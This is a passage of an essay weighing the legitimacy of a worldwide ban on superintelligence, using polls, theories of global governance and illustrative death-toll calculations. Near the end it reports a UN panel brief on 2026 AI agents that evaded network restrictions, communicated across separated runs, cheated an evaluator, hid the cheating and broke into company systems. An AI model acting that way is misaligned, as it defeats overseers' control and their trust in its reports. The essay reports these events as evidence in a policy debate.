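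The case for a ban would be stronger if opposition to superhuman AI grew as people learned more. The Bryson Gillette poll seems to show this, but its test of knowledge may partly measure worry instead. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But Bryson Gillette asked, among other things, whether AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. Someone who believes it can will score higher and also have more reason to worry.

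Depending on the question and pollster, about half to two thirds of respondents supported a pause or stricter conditions, and fewer than a quarter opposed a pause in the Verasight and YouGov polls. These polls are still fair evidence that most Americans are uneasy about superintelligence, though weak evidence that they have decided to forbid it. They are also better evidence than the government has for the opposite view, because Americans have never held an election mainly about superintelligence. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recommends informed public deliberation on whether to accept the risks of a disputed technology, and neither a poll nor a president's speech can replace that.

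None of these questions asked Americans whether foreigners could stop them from developing AI. A person may want her own government to pause AI and still be furious if China ordered the pause. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations were among the three most popular answers, ahead of technology companies. This suggests more openness to outside involvement than Trump showed at the UN, but wanting scientists to have a say is very different from accepting a ban imposed by other governments.

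The polls also covered only the United States. Pakistanis or Kenyans might worry less than Americans about extinction and more about missing out on new medicines, so an American majority for or against a ban doesn't show what they want.

Where people cannot vote their rulers out or criticise them safely, it is much harder to tell whether the government speaks for them, and polls are less reliable because people may be afraid to answer honestly. If an authoritarian government's refusal of a ban doesn't count for this reason, its acceptance doesn't count either, which is awkward for supporters of a ban led by the United States and China. The leaders of Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates who signed the Call for Control would then have no better claim to represent their peoples than a dictator who rejected it.

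Doubting that a dictator speaks for his people does not make anyone else their representative. A foreign government that overrode his refusal of a ban would be guessing what his subjects wanted, and they could not vote it out either. Other countries have a practical reason to deal with him, since he can close the data centres. But his refusal deserves less moral weight than that of a government whose citizens were free to argue about the danger and still rejected a ban.

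Even in a democracy, a majority can ignore the minorities it governs. Subedi interprets the right to development as requiring, at a minimum, that minorities take part in designing and carrying out development policy. Peoples have used this right against their own governments. Kenya evicted the Endorois, a herding community, from their ancestral land to make way for a game reserve. In 2010, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had violated their right to development.

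The Endorois case is a problem for a government that invokes self-determination against a ban, because if Kenya may tell foreigners that its people choose their own development, the Endorois may make the same claim against Kenya. A community inside a country that builds superintelligence could likewise object that nobody consulted it, as the Saami did about the balloon flight over their homeland. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights already defends the right of peasants to choose which farming technologies suit them best.

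Smaller peoples could also lose out under a ban. A remote community with few doctors might have gained more than most from medical AI, and its national government might trade that benefit for something else the government wanted. If only governments negotiate, the community would have no way to object to the ban or the trade.

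## Why some hold that only a shared procedure can bind dissenters

A remote community that had no part in the talks could object to a ban on superintelligence even if the ban turned out to be wise, because its complaint would be about who decided. Some people think this complaint counts equally against those who want to build superintelligence and those who want to ban it. They hold that being right does not entitle either side to impose its answer, but that a decision either way can bind those who lose if they had a fair part in making it.

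Supporters of this view start from the fact that informed people disagree about the danger of superintelligence and about how much risk its benefits would justify. If being right were enough to confer authority, both sides would claim it, and the more powerful side would get its way. A fair procedure gives the losers a reason to comply even if they still think the decision is a mistake. The philosopher Buchanan and the political scientist Keohane call this a content-independent reason in their article *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). Their example is a club member who should follow the rules because she agreed to, whether or not she thinks a particular rule is good. People don't choose to join humanity as they would a club, so a decision about superintelligence would have to get its authority from how people made it.

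### Everyone affected or everyone coerced

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." They illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Even if the American public had approved the scheme, the people in the storms would have had no say. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* points out that a decision that is democratic in one country can be experienced as tyranny in another.

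The philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its widest form in 2007. He argued that it is circular to ask whom a decision actually affects, because the answer depends on what people decide, which depends on who takes part. He therefore included everyone whom the decision might possibly affect. As Fung and Gray explain, everyone in the world would then have a vote, through representatives, on every such decision. A Latin American friend of the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. Such a wide vote seems absurd for most national policies, but much less so for superintelligence, which could kill people in every country.

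In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) uses a narrower test, which includes everyone whom a decision coerces. Coercion puts one person under another's will, so a state that coerces someone owes her a justification. Abizadeh argues that, for a democrat, this takes more than a good argument, because she must be able to take part, as a free and equal person, in deciding how the state uses its power. Since border guards use force against foreigners as well as citizens, he concludes that foreigners should have a say in border policy.

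Abizadeh also distinguishes being subject to coercion from being successfully coerced. A law against murder applies to people who would never kill anyone, and American border law applies to a Zambian who has no wish to visit the United States. Both are subject to a threat of force, which Abizadeh thinks is enough to require a justification.

Under Goodin's test, both building and banning superintelligence require everyone's participation. Abizadeh's test gives a different result because it depends on coercion, which Abizadeh ties to intentional acts and threats. Builders threaten nobody with force. If their model killed everyone by accident, that would be far worse than coercion, but it would not clearly be coercion. A ban does threaten would-be builders with force, and it applies even to people who will never train a model. The girl in the Azerbaijani village would therefore be entitled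 to a say in the ban but not in the building project, even though the ban protects her and the project might kill her.

Building also depends on coercion, because the police would arrest anyone who broke into a data centre to switch it off. But this kind of coercion is not enough to require a global vote, since the police protect bakeries in the same way.

The better conclusion is that coercion is not the only thing that entitles people to a say. Abizadeh's argument allows for this, since he writes that he left the all-affected principle aside because he did not need it, without rejecting it. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) goes further. It finds serious difficulties in the related test of who is subject to the law, and suggests treating that test as part of the all-affected principle.

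Political philosophers also disagree about what counts as coercion. David Miller replied to Abizadeh that immigration controls only prevent people from doing something, which he thinks does not require democratic justification. Abizadeh answered him in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). If Miller is right, a ban might also be mere prevention, since a country that may not build superintelligence can still do almost anything else. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, another critique of Abizadeh, argues that coercion needs democratic approval only from people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. On that view, a two-year pause would be easier to justify than a ban that lasted until superintelligence was safe, because nobody knows when that would be.

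### Why the consent of states is not enough

Governments already have a shared procedure, treaty negotiation, but it works badly for global public goods, which benefit everyone and from which no country can be excluded. The ozone layer is an example, and protection from a runaway superintelligence would be another. A country benefits whether or not it contributes, so it is tempted to leave the effort to others, and the principle of state consent allows it to stay out of a treaty.

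Many international lawyers have concluded that the world needs institutions in which unwilling states can be outvoted. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) examined whether such institutions were emerging in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. He found that international law still depended largely on consent, but that governments increasingly bypassed it through informal arrangements and rules that powerful states imposed on their own. In 1945, for instance, an American court ruled, without any vote by foreign governments, that American competition law could apply to agreements made abroad if they were meant to affect the American market and did so.

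Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch*, note that Krisch mainly describes this trend and does not set out to judge it. In a footnote, though, he calls the case against consent one-sided because it leaves out arguments about who should make the decision. His findings suggest that abandoning state consent in the hope of a fairer procedure could leave weak countries with neither a right to refuse nor a vote.

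Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as the test of legitimacy for another reason. Many governments abuse their own citizens, and a government without legitimacy has none to pass on to an international body. Requiring every state to agree would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". Democracies' consent counts for more but is still not enough. A weak democracy may join because staying out would harm it too much, and all democracies tend to neglect foreigners. A democracy also cannot always block an institution by withholding its consent. If it were waging an unjust war, for example, its objection would not discredit a body created to restrain such wars. Supporters of a ban could say the same of a democracy building superintelligence, but they would first have to show that building it was a comparable wrong.

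Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard for institutions such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for countries without being a world government. An institution has the right to rule if it broadly meets these conditions:

- Democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it, though not necessarily every one of them.
- It does not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as those to physical security and subsistence.
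- It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- It follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it announces.
- It explains its decisions, lets outsiders check them, and can revise both its goals and the rules about whom it answers to.

The second, third and fourth conditions are matters of degree. An institution may fall short on one or two of them if the alternative is grim enough and the institution is able and willing to improve. This exception would be easy to abuse, because supporters of a ban and people who want to beat a rival to superintelligence both say the alternative is catastrophe. The standard may also be too lenient for enforcing a ban, because Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that generally do not use force. An institution that could ultimately call for military action would need a stronger justification.

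### What the winners owe the losers

If the world held a fair vote on superintelligence and Pakistan lost, the winners would owe Pakistan more than an accurate count, whichever side Pakistan had taken.

Decision makers would have to hear a dissenting people's objections while the decision could still change. The Marshallese got a hearing at the United Nations, but only after the United States had begun testing nuclear bombs in their islands, and the United States voted on the complaint against itself. Abizadeh also rules out simple majority voting in which a permanent majority imposes its will on a permanent minority without giving reasons. People without a vote can still have some influence. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak at a council and a duty on decision makers to review how their choices affect others. Either would have given the Saami more influence than they had before the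 balloon flight was planned.

The winners would also owe Pakistan a public justification. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their most controversial policies in public and give critics time to respond. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, which gives the buyer good reason to suspect that something is wrong. An AI company that hid its safety tests would invite the same suspicion. But a body enforcing a ban might have a good reason for some secrecy, because publishing a discovery about how to train superintelligence could help someone build it. Buchanan and Keohane accept that the case for openness can sometimes be overridden. Outside experts could examine the secret material in confidence, though Pakistan would need some of its own experts among them.

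The losers would keep their most basic rights whatever the vote. A ban could meet this condition if it left people free to use existing medicine and protected them from shortages the ban caused. The condition seems harder for a decision to build to meet, because no one can guarantee the losers' physical security if builders might lose control of what they build. The builders could answer that people also die because of delay, but they would have to show that failing to develop a cure violates a person's rights in the same way as endangering that person.

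Finally, the losers could ask for a review of the decision. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaty behind an institution. This would give opponents of a ban a date by which to gather evidence and persuade others, though opponents of building might never get one.

### A vote with no next time

People who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they may win the next one. A party that thinks a new tax is ruinous can campaign to repeal it. But if the world voted to build superintelligence and it killed everyone, no one would be left to campaign. If it gave its owners permanent control of the world, the losers would survive but could never reverse the decision. They would become the kind of permanent minority that Abizadeh worries about, as might most of the people who voted with the majority.

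Majorities do make irreversible decisions. Parliaments vote for wars in which soldiers die, and a new dam may flood a valley for good. But the soldiers' families can vote the government out, and the people of the valley can claim compensation and may win the argument about the next dam. Democracies can accept such losses because people remain to hold the decision makers to account, but no one would remain after human extinction.

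People could also lose the power to review a decision while keeping the legal right to do so. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens need to understand the reasons they are given and judge whether their rulers are doing well. Under a superintelligence's authority, they might be unable to do either, even if it meant them no harm. They could still hold elections, but without understanding what they were voting on.

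Some philosophers would answer that losers have a better reason to accept a vote than the hope of winning later, because the vote gave each person an equal say even if the decision is final. This reply is good when the decision leaves people as equals, but much weaker when it might give a few people permanent power over everyone else. Mill argued that a person should not be allowed to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. A majority that risked permanent domination would similarly be using political equality to give it up, for other people as well as for itself.

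Voting repeatedly would not solve the problem. Suppose the world votes every year and each time there is a 10% chance that the supporters of building win. The chance that their opponents win ten votes in a row is

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35,

so there is a 65% chance that building gets approval within a decade. Real votes would not be independent of one another, but the imbalance would remain. Opponents have to win every time, while supporters need to win only once. A fair procedure could therefore reasonably demand wider or more lasting agreement for building than for waiting.

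A pause is easier to reverse than a decision to build superintelligence, but not for people like the 80-year-old woman, who might die before it ended. Building could be irreversible for everyone, including those who would otherwise have corrected the mistake. A vote to build is therefore harder to make legitimate than a vote to pause, provided the danger is more than negligible.

A ban may be reversible even if its text says "permanent". If Congress passed the Sanders bill, a later Congress could repeal it. But a worldwide ban would have the same defect as building superintelligence if its opponents could never get it lifted. This might happen if a few governments could block repeal forever, or if the enforcers became too powerful for anyone to remove. Less obviously, it could happen if the ban stopped the research needed to find out whether superintelligence could be made safe. Even if opponents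 could request a review every five years, they would never have new evidence to present.

Regular review would remove much of this defect, but the treaty would have to specify what happens if governments can't agree. If the ban then expired, one failed meeting could allow a mistake that nobody could correct. If it continued, countries that wanted superintelligence might wait a very long time. Continuing the ban is safer, but fair to those countries only if they have a real chance of winning a later review.

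### Doubts about democracy beyond the state

All this assumes that the world's people can make binding decisions together. Thomas Nagel doubted it in his 2005 article *The Problem of Global Justice*. He thought citizens could demand equal treatment from one another because their state forces them to obey laws it makes in their name. There is no world government that does this. International institutions mostly rest on bargains between states, so in Nagel's view they do not give a Pakistani a claim to equal treatment by Americans.

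Nagel still thought that everyone has basic rights against violence, and that people have some duty to rescue others from immediate danger wherever they live. The girl in Azerbaijan could therefore object to the risk even if she had no right to a vote. Nagel also expected fair global institutions, if they ever came, to grow out of unfair ones that served the powerful. That offers some encouragement to supporters of a ban led by the United States and China, but Pakistan would have no assurance that fair institutions would ever follow.

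Miller doubts that the world meets the conditions democracy needs. Citizens have to trust one another enough to compromise and to believe that the winners will not exploit them. He thinks a shared national identity helps create this trust, and the world as a whole has no such identity. Buchanan and Keohane largely agree about the facts. No worldwide public regularly discusses common problems, many governments are undemocratic, and people do not even agree that global government is desirable. Superintelligence might be an easier case because it raises the question of survival, which matters to everyone, however little else they have in common. But people would still need a good deal of trust to accept losing a vote on superintelligence.

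Buchanan and Keohane conclude that global institutions need a standard other than global democracy. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, likewise argues that such institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor based on a free and fair agreement. This is a sensible answer to Nagel and Miller, but accepting it means conceding a lot to people who would impose a decision on the grounds that they are right. An institution that bases its authority on good results has to persuade dissenters that the results are good, which is what they dispute.

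If only a shared procedure can bind dissenters, and no adequate one exists, then nobody may yet bind anyone. In practice this favours those building superintelligence, who can carry on unless somebody stops them, even though they would have no more right to endanger the world than others have to impose a ban. A short pause while governments created a procedure would be easier to defend than either building or a ban, since it would leave both choices open. But somebody would have to enforce the pause before the procedure existed, and a government that refused to stop could fairly ask who had given them the authority.

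## Whether being denied a benefit is as serious as being put at risk

Even a short pause might let people die whom a superintelligence could have cured. Supporters of a ban often reply that a builder endangers other people, while a government that forbids building only withholds a benefit from them. If they are right, a ban needs far less justification than building does, and a country that wanted the medicine has little to complain about. If they are wrong, the governments behind a ban, like builders, are imposing a deadly risk on people who never agreed to it.

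Suppose the girl in the Azerbaijani village has a grandfather with a failing heart. Launching a superintelligence might kill her, and banning it might leave him to die of a disease that it would have cured. Neither outcome is certain, so the question is whether putting one person at risk of being killed is worse than taking away another's chance of being saved.

### Worse off than what?

Harming someone usually means leaving her worse off than in some other situation, which philosophers call the baseline. The three main candidates for the baseline are what would otherwise have happened, how she fared before, and what she was entitled to.

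If the baseline is what would otherwise have happened, the asymmetry disappears. Suppose that without the ban the grandfather would have got the treatment and lived another 20 years. The ban then deprives him of those 20 years, just as a bullet would have. But too many disappointments count as harms on this baseline. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has only failed to give him a present.

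Under the same baseline, builders bear too little responsibility. If a Chinese company is going to launch next month anyway, an American company that launches today leaves the girl only a month worse off, even if its system kills her. The Chinese company could make the same argument about the American one.

Comparing people with how they fared before favours a ban, because extinction would leave the girl far worse off than she is today, whereas a ban would take nothing from her grandfather that he already has. But this baseline excuses some clear harms. If a stranger locks a surgeon out of the hospital just before an operation that would let a paralysed woman walk, she is no worse off than she was the day before, but the stranger has plainly harmed her. The grandfather's case is even harder for this baseline to handle, because his health is getting worse. Bostrom argues that "the baseline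 is not safe", since people will go on falling ill and dying if nothing changes.

The paralysed woman and Robin may differ because she had a claim to her operation and he had no claim to the golf clubs. This suggests comparing how people fare with what they were entitled to. The girl is entitled not to be killed. Her grandfather can't demand that anyone invent a cure for him, but he may be entitled to use one that exists, or to benefit from the work of people who want to develop one. How far this entitlement extends depends on the danger to others. Nobody has a right to a medicine if making it will probably kill the neighbours, but the neighbours could hardly object if making it put them in only the slightest danger.

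Entitlement fits ordinary judgements best, but it can't settle the dispute by itself, because it supports the claim that imposing a risk is more serious than denying a benefit only if building violates other people's rights, which the builders deny. It also implies that the difference in seriousness grows with the danger, so a government that banned something almost harmless could not say that it was only withholding a benefit.

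### A patient barred from a medicine

The word "withholds" also covers two different acts. A company that never develops a heart drug fails to help the grandfather. Police who stop him from buying one prevent him from helping himself, which is more serious.

In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), an American appeals court considered a complaint about being denied a benefit. Abigail Burroughs had died of cancer at 21 after failing to get experimental drugs. A group named after her argued that dying patients had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed only the first stage of human testing, and it compared the government to someone who holds back a rescuer. The court rejected the argument by eight votes to two. It found no such right in American history and tradition, and pointed out that governments had long regulated risky drugs.

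Whatever their legal rights, those patients had a stronger moral complaint than a country facing a ban on superintelligence, because the drugs mainly endangered the people who took them. Suppose instead that the only factory able to make a drug had a 1% chance of exploding and destroying the town. A mayor who closed it would still be stopping patients from helping themselves, rather than merely declining to help them. But he could justify the closure by the danger to everyone else, without claiming to protect the patients from their own choices.

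How closely a ban resembles this depends on the country. It would stop Americans and Chinese from building a superintelligence to treat their own patients. Azerbaijan is in no position to build one, so the ban would instead stop foreigners who might have helped its patients. Stopping a rescuer is a serious wrong if he was on his way. But if the builders meant to charge more for the treatment than anyone in the village could pay, the grandfather would be no worse off under the ban.

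A company that could build superintelligence and chooses not to is in a different position from a government that forbids others to build it. Knutsson contrasts someone who skips critical aircraft safety checks with an adult who decides not to have a child. The first clearly exposes passengers to a risk, but it would be a stretch to say that the second exposes people to every danger the child might have reduced. Knutsson does not commit himself on whether such omissions matter less. If they do, a company that voluntarily stops work deserves little blame. Governments that send inspectors and impose sanctions can't use the same defence, because these are actions rather than omissions.

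### Cures and luxuries

The kind of benefit people lose also matters. In a 1999 article, the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin accepted that a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from something worse. She also imagined a rich man who flies over an island dropping gold as gifts. A piece worth $5 million breaks an islander's arm. The islander is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man has wronged him by injuring him without asking to give him something he did not need.

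Knutsson draws on this work when he calls a benefit "pure" if it does not reduce anything bad. He finds it especially wrong to risk great harm to some people for the pure benefit of others. But he warns that pure benefits are rarer than they seem, since even entertainment may relieve boredom.

Preventing disease is not a pure benefit, and disease causes most deaths. *Public health round-up* reports a World Health Organization estimate that noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease and dementia, caused 74% of deaths in 2023. But superintelligence might also bring benefits that relieve no suffering. Bostrom and colleagues mention space settlement and richer experiences alongside better health. Someone who already lives decently could reasonably want to settle space or have richer experiences, but could not reasonably ask a stranger to risk death for them.

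Very long lives are harder to classify. If 70 years were enough for anyone, centuries more would be purely a benefit. Bostrom rejects this idea, which compares a life to a cup that is full at about 70. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value more time even when they are ill, but the question was about months, not centuries. The grandfather's claim to another ten years is still much stronger than a healthy billionaire's claim to another thousand.

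### An illustrative sum

Even if a lost cure counts fully as a loss, a ban could still prevent more deaths than it causes. The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts.

About 63 million people died in 2025, out of a world population of 8.2 billion, according to Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year*. Call it 60 million and 8 billion. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths every year, and that a ban delays it by ten years. The ban then costs

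10 × 30 million = 300 million lives.

Launching with a 3.75% risk of killing everyone has the same expected toll:

0.0375 × 8 billion = 300 million lives.

On these assumptions, a ban saves lives overall if it removes more than 3.75 percentage points of risk, and leads to more deaths if it removes less.

The sum counts the death of an 88-year-old the same as the death of a child. Health researchers often count years of life instead. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of deaths at each age by the standard life expectancy at that age. If the average person alive has 40 years left, as Bostrom assumes, extinction would destroy 320 billion years of life. People who die of disease are usually older than average. If preventing each death added 20 years, the ban would lead to the loss of 6 billion years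 of life, which equals the expected loss from a risk of extinction of about 1.9%.

The medical gain might also be smaller. If superintelligence prevented a tenth of deaths instead of half, the ban would lead to 60 million additional deaths, and the break-even risk would be 0.75%. Or narrow AI, built for particular jobs such as designing drugs, might deliver half the benefit during the ban. That would reduce the additional deaths to 150 million and the break-even risk to about 1.9%.

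Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Trials could slow a superintelligence's medicines too, but that would not make the ban less harmful. If the treatments always arrived five years after launch, a ten-year ban would still postpone them by ten years.

Other assumptions favour building superintelligence. If it cut the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400, as in Bostrom's model, it would prevent about 540 million of the decade's 600 million deaths.

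| Assumption changed | Cost of a ten-year ban | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 million lives | 3.75% |
| Count years of life, with 20 for each death prevented | 6 billion years | 1.9% |
| Superintelligence prevents only a tenth of deaths | 60 million lives | 0.75% |
| Narrow AI delivers half the benefit during the ban | 150 million lives | 1.9% |
| All three of the changes above | 600 million years | 0.2% |
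| Superintelligence cuts the death rate to 1 in 1,400 | 540 million lives | 6.8% |

Suppose the ban would remove a 2% risk, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths or 6.4 billion years of life. On the original assumptions, the ban would lose more lives than it saves. Counting years of life instead of deaths reverses the result, as does assuming either a smaller medical gain or help from narrow AI. The ban saves more than it loses on every line of the table if it removes a 10% risk, and on no line if it removes only 0.1%. Between those extremes, the answer depends on medical guesses that nobody can check yet.

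The answer also depends on how much safer the delay makes the eventual launch. If launching today carries a 10% risk and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, it falls to about 3.5% in ten years. The ban then saves about 520 million expected lives and loses 300 million. If research cuts the risk by only 3% a year, the risk falls to 7.4% over the same period, and the ban saves about 210 million lives, fewer than the 300 million it loses.

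A badly timed pause could add to the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI lab that pauses while its computing power keeps growing. The lab's existing model remains somewhat dangerous during the pause, but the lab catches up faster afterwards and so reduces its later exposure to danger. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the lab waits and removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins after about month 13 adds more hazard than it removes.

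These figures assume that danger rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If danger rises faster than that, catching up after a pause could add risk. The saving also depends on computing power continuing to grow. If it doesn't, a pause that teaches researchers nothing only prolongs the exposure. A worldwide ban that froze computing power would therefore need to produce real progress in safety research.

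### What the sum leaves out

A reader on LessWrong complained that such calculations assume away almost all the moral problems. Bostrom answered that counting only the interests of the living could be one view among several to be weighed in a "moral parliament". Under some of the other views, it would matter who bears each loss.

Extinction would kill everyone, while a delay would mostly kill people who were already near death. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, gives 11.4 deaths a year per 1,000 Europeans and 7.5 per 1,000 Africans. Europe's rate is higher because 21% of its people are 65 or over, compared with 4% of Africans. Counting deaths therefore makes a ban look worse for Europe. Counting years of life shifts the loss towards Africa, where about 42 of every 1,000 babies die in their first year, compared with 3 in Europe. But the medical care that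 European babies already get would save many of those babies without superintelligence.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich ones, even though they are younger. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore want a shorter delay. This is a serious point against a long ban, provided the new medicines would reach poor people.

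Neither the girl nor her grandfather has agreed to building superintelligence or to banning it. Most Americans do seem willing to wait, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll that corroborates the Future of Life Institute's. But those Americans can accept the loss only for themselves, not for a sick man in Azerbaijan. The lack of consent counts against both decisions, but more heavily against building, because the builders would create a new danger, while a ban would leave the grandfather with a disease that nobody gave him.

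The sum also leaves out future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from a ten-year delay. Knutsson, however, denies that the absence of happy future lives is bad.

### Lifting a ban and undoing a death

Lifting a ban would not bring back people who died waiting. For the grandfather, the ban could be as final as extinction, so its supporters should say that it is reversible only for people who are still alive. If researchers proved after four years that superintelligence was safe, governments could end the ban early and limit the loss to 120 million lives, whereas nobody could stop an extinction partway and save the rest.

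This advantage is worth little if governments never use it. In the first calculation, another 30 million lives are lost with each further year of delay. A 50-year ban would mean 1.5 billion lives lost, and it would have to reduce the risk by nearly 19 percentage points to make up for them.

Bostrom explains how a temporary ban could drag on without anyone intending it. Governments could keep postponing a launch date, like a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water and then keeps putting it off. The people in charge are also rarely very old or very ill, so they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and so may their successors. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it when one international body controls the timing. A worldwide ban would probably need such a body.

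Bostrom and colleagues want compensation for people put at risk. Governments behind a ban could also compensate patients for part of their loss while it lasted, by paying for heart treatment, vaccines and narrow medical AI. The grandfather might still die, but he would have received something in return. Builders could likewise pay the girl before a launch, since a promise to pay her afterwards would be worthless if the launch killed her.

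### How much of the asymmetry survives

The asymmetry claim can't be absolute. If no medical benefit could ever justify endangering someone else, an ambulance could not speed to a hospital. A more moderate version gives extra weight to deaths that someone causes, compared with deaths that he stops others from preventing. If that weight is *w*, the break-even risk in the first sum becomes

3.75% / *w*.

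Someone who counted a death from a launch as twice as bad as a death from a ban would accept a risk of about 1.9%. Someone who counted it as ten times as bad would accept about 0.4%.

There are good reasons to give being put at risk more weight than being denied a benefit. The builders would create the danger themselves, the girl would face it whether or not she got any of the medicine, and some of the benefits they offer are luxuries. But governments that use force to keep patients from a cure also act without those patients' consent, so they cannot fairly treat their deaths as counting for almost nothing. Giving risk two or three times the weight seems easier to defend than giving it a hundred times the weight, though no argument settles the exact number.

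Counting the girl's death two or three times as much as her grandfather's changes the result of the first sum only when the ban would remove a risk of between about 1% and 3.75%. Above that range, the ban saves more lives than it loses even when every death counts equally. Below it, the patients' loss is greater even with the extra weight.

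## How much danger justifies overriding dissent, and who judges it

Nobody knows how likely superintelligence is to kill all humans, and informed people's guesses range from almost zero to about 50%. A ban would be fairly easy to defend if everyone knew the risk was 10%, and hardly anyone would want one if everyone knew it was one in a billion. Mill's harm principle works well when the danger is established, as when a smelter's fumes have already ruined the neighbours' crops, but it helps much less when one government sees a grave danger and another honestly doesn't.

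The governments may also agree on how great the danger is and still disagree about how much danger is worth accepting. Better evidence could settle a dispute about the size of the danger, but not one about how much to accept.

### What the evidence shows

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 independent experts. The panel's first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examines the break-in at Hugging Face. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without a human directing the individual steps.

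The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes its co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that humans could lose control of an AI if it had the wrong goal, was able to pursue that goal, and worked in an environment that did not stop it. All three conditions came together outside the laboratory that summer. The panel's brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one, but the panel doesn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That seems right, because the fact that people stopped these agents is little evidence of whether they could stop much more capable ones.

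World leaders drew opposite conclusions. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Less than an hour later, Trump dismissed the danger with his comparison to climate change, though the 2018 climate report he referred to did not say that everyone would die. Borenstein describes the panel as warning of a "slight but real" potential for catastrophe, but the panel gave no probability.

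Numerical estimates of the danger have to come from surveys. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel of AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

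| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid case comes close to superintelligence, so the gap of eight percentage points by 2100 gives a very rough idea of how much danger a ban might remove. The figure is too high as an estimate of the risk of extinction, because it includes disasters that kill as few as 10% of people. It may be too low as an estimate of the danger from a true superintelligence, which would be more capable than the AI in the rapid case.

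Some people close to the technology are more worried. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. An Anthropic researcher put it above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). These people know a great deal, but their views may not be representative of experts, because those who think the danger is negligible seldom write essays about it.

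Broader surveys of AI researchers give a mixed picture. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, which asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats did not dominate their answers. But a researcher who worries most about job losses, which she considers certain, may still think there is a 5% risk of extinction.

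For a long time, the most quoted figure came from an older survey, conducted in 2023. In it, 1,321 AI researchers put the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the question was framed. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question had produced similar answers, with medians of 5% or 10%. The critics could still object that all four versions prompted respondents to think about extinction.

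### Why sceptics doubt the danger

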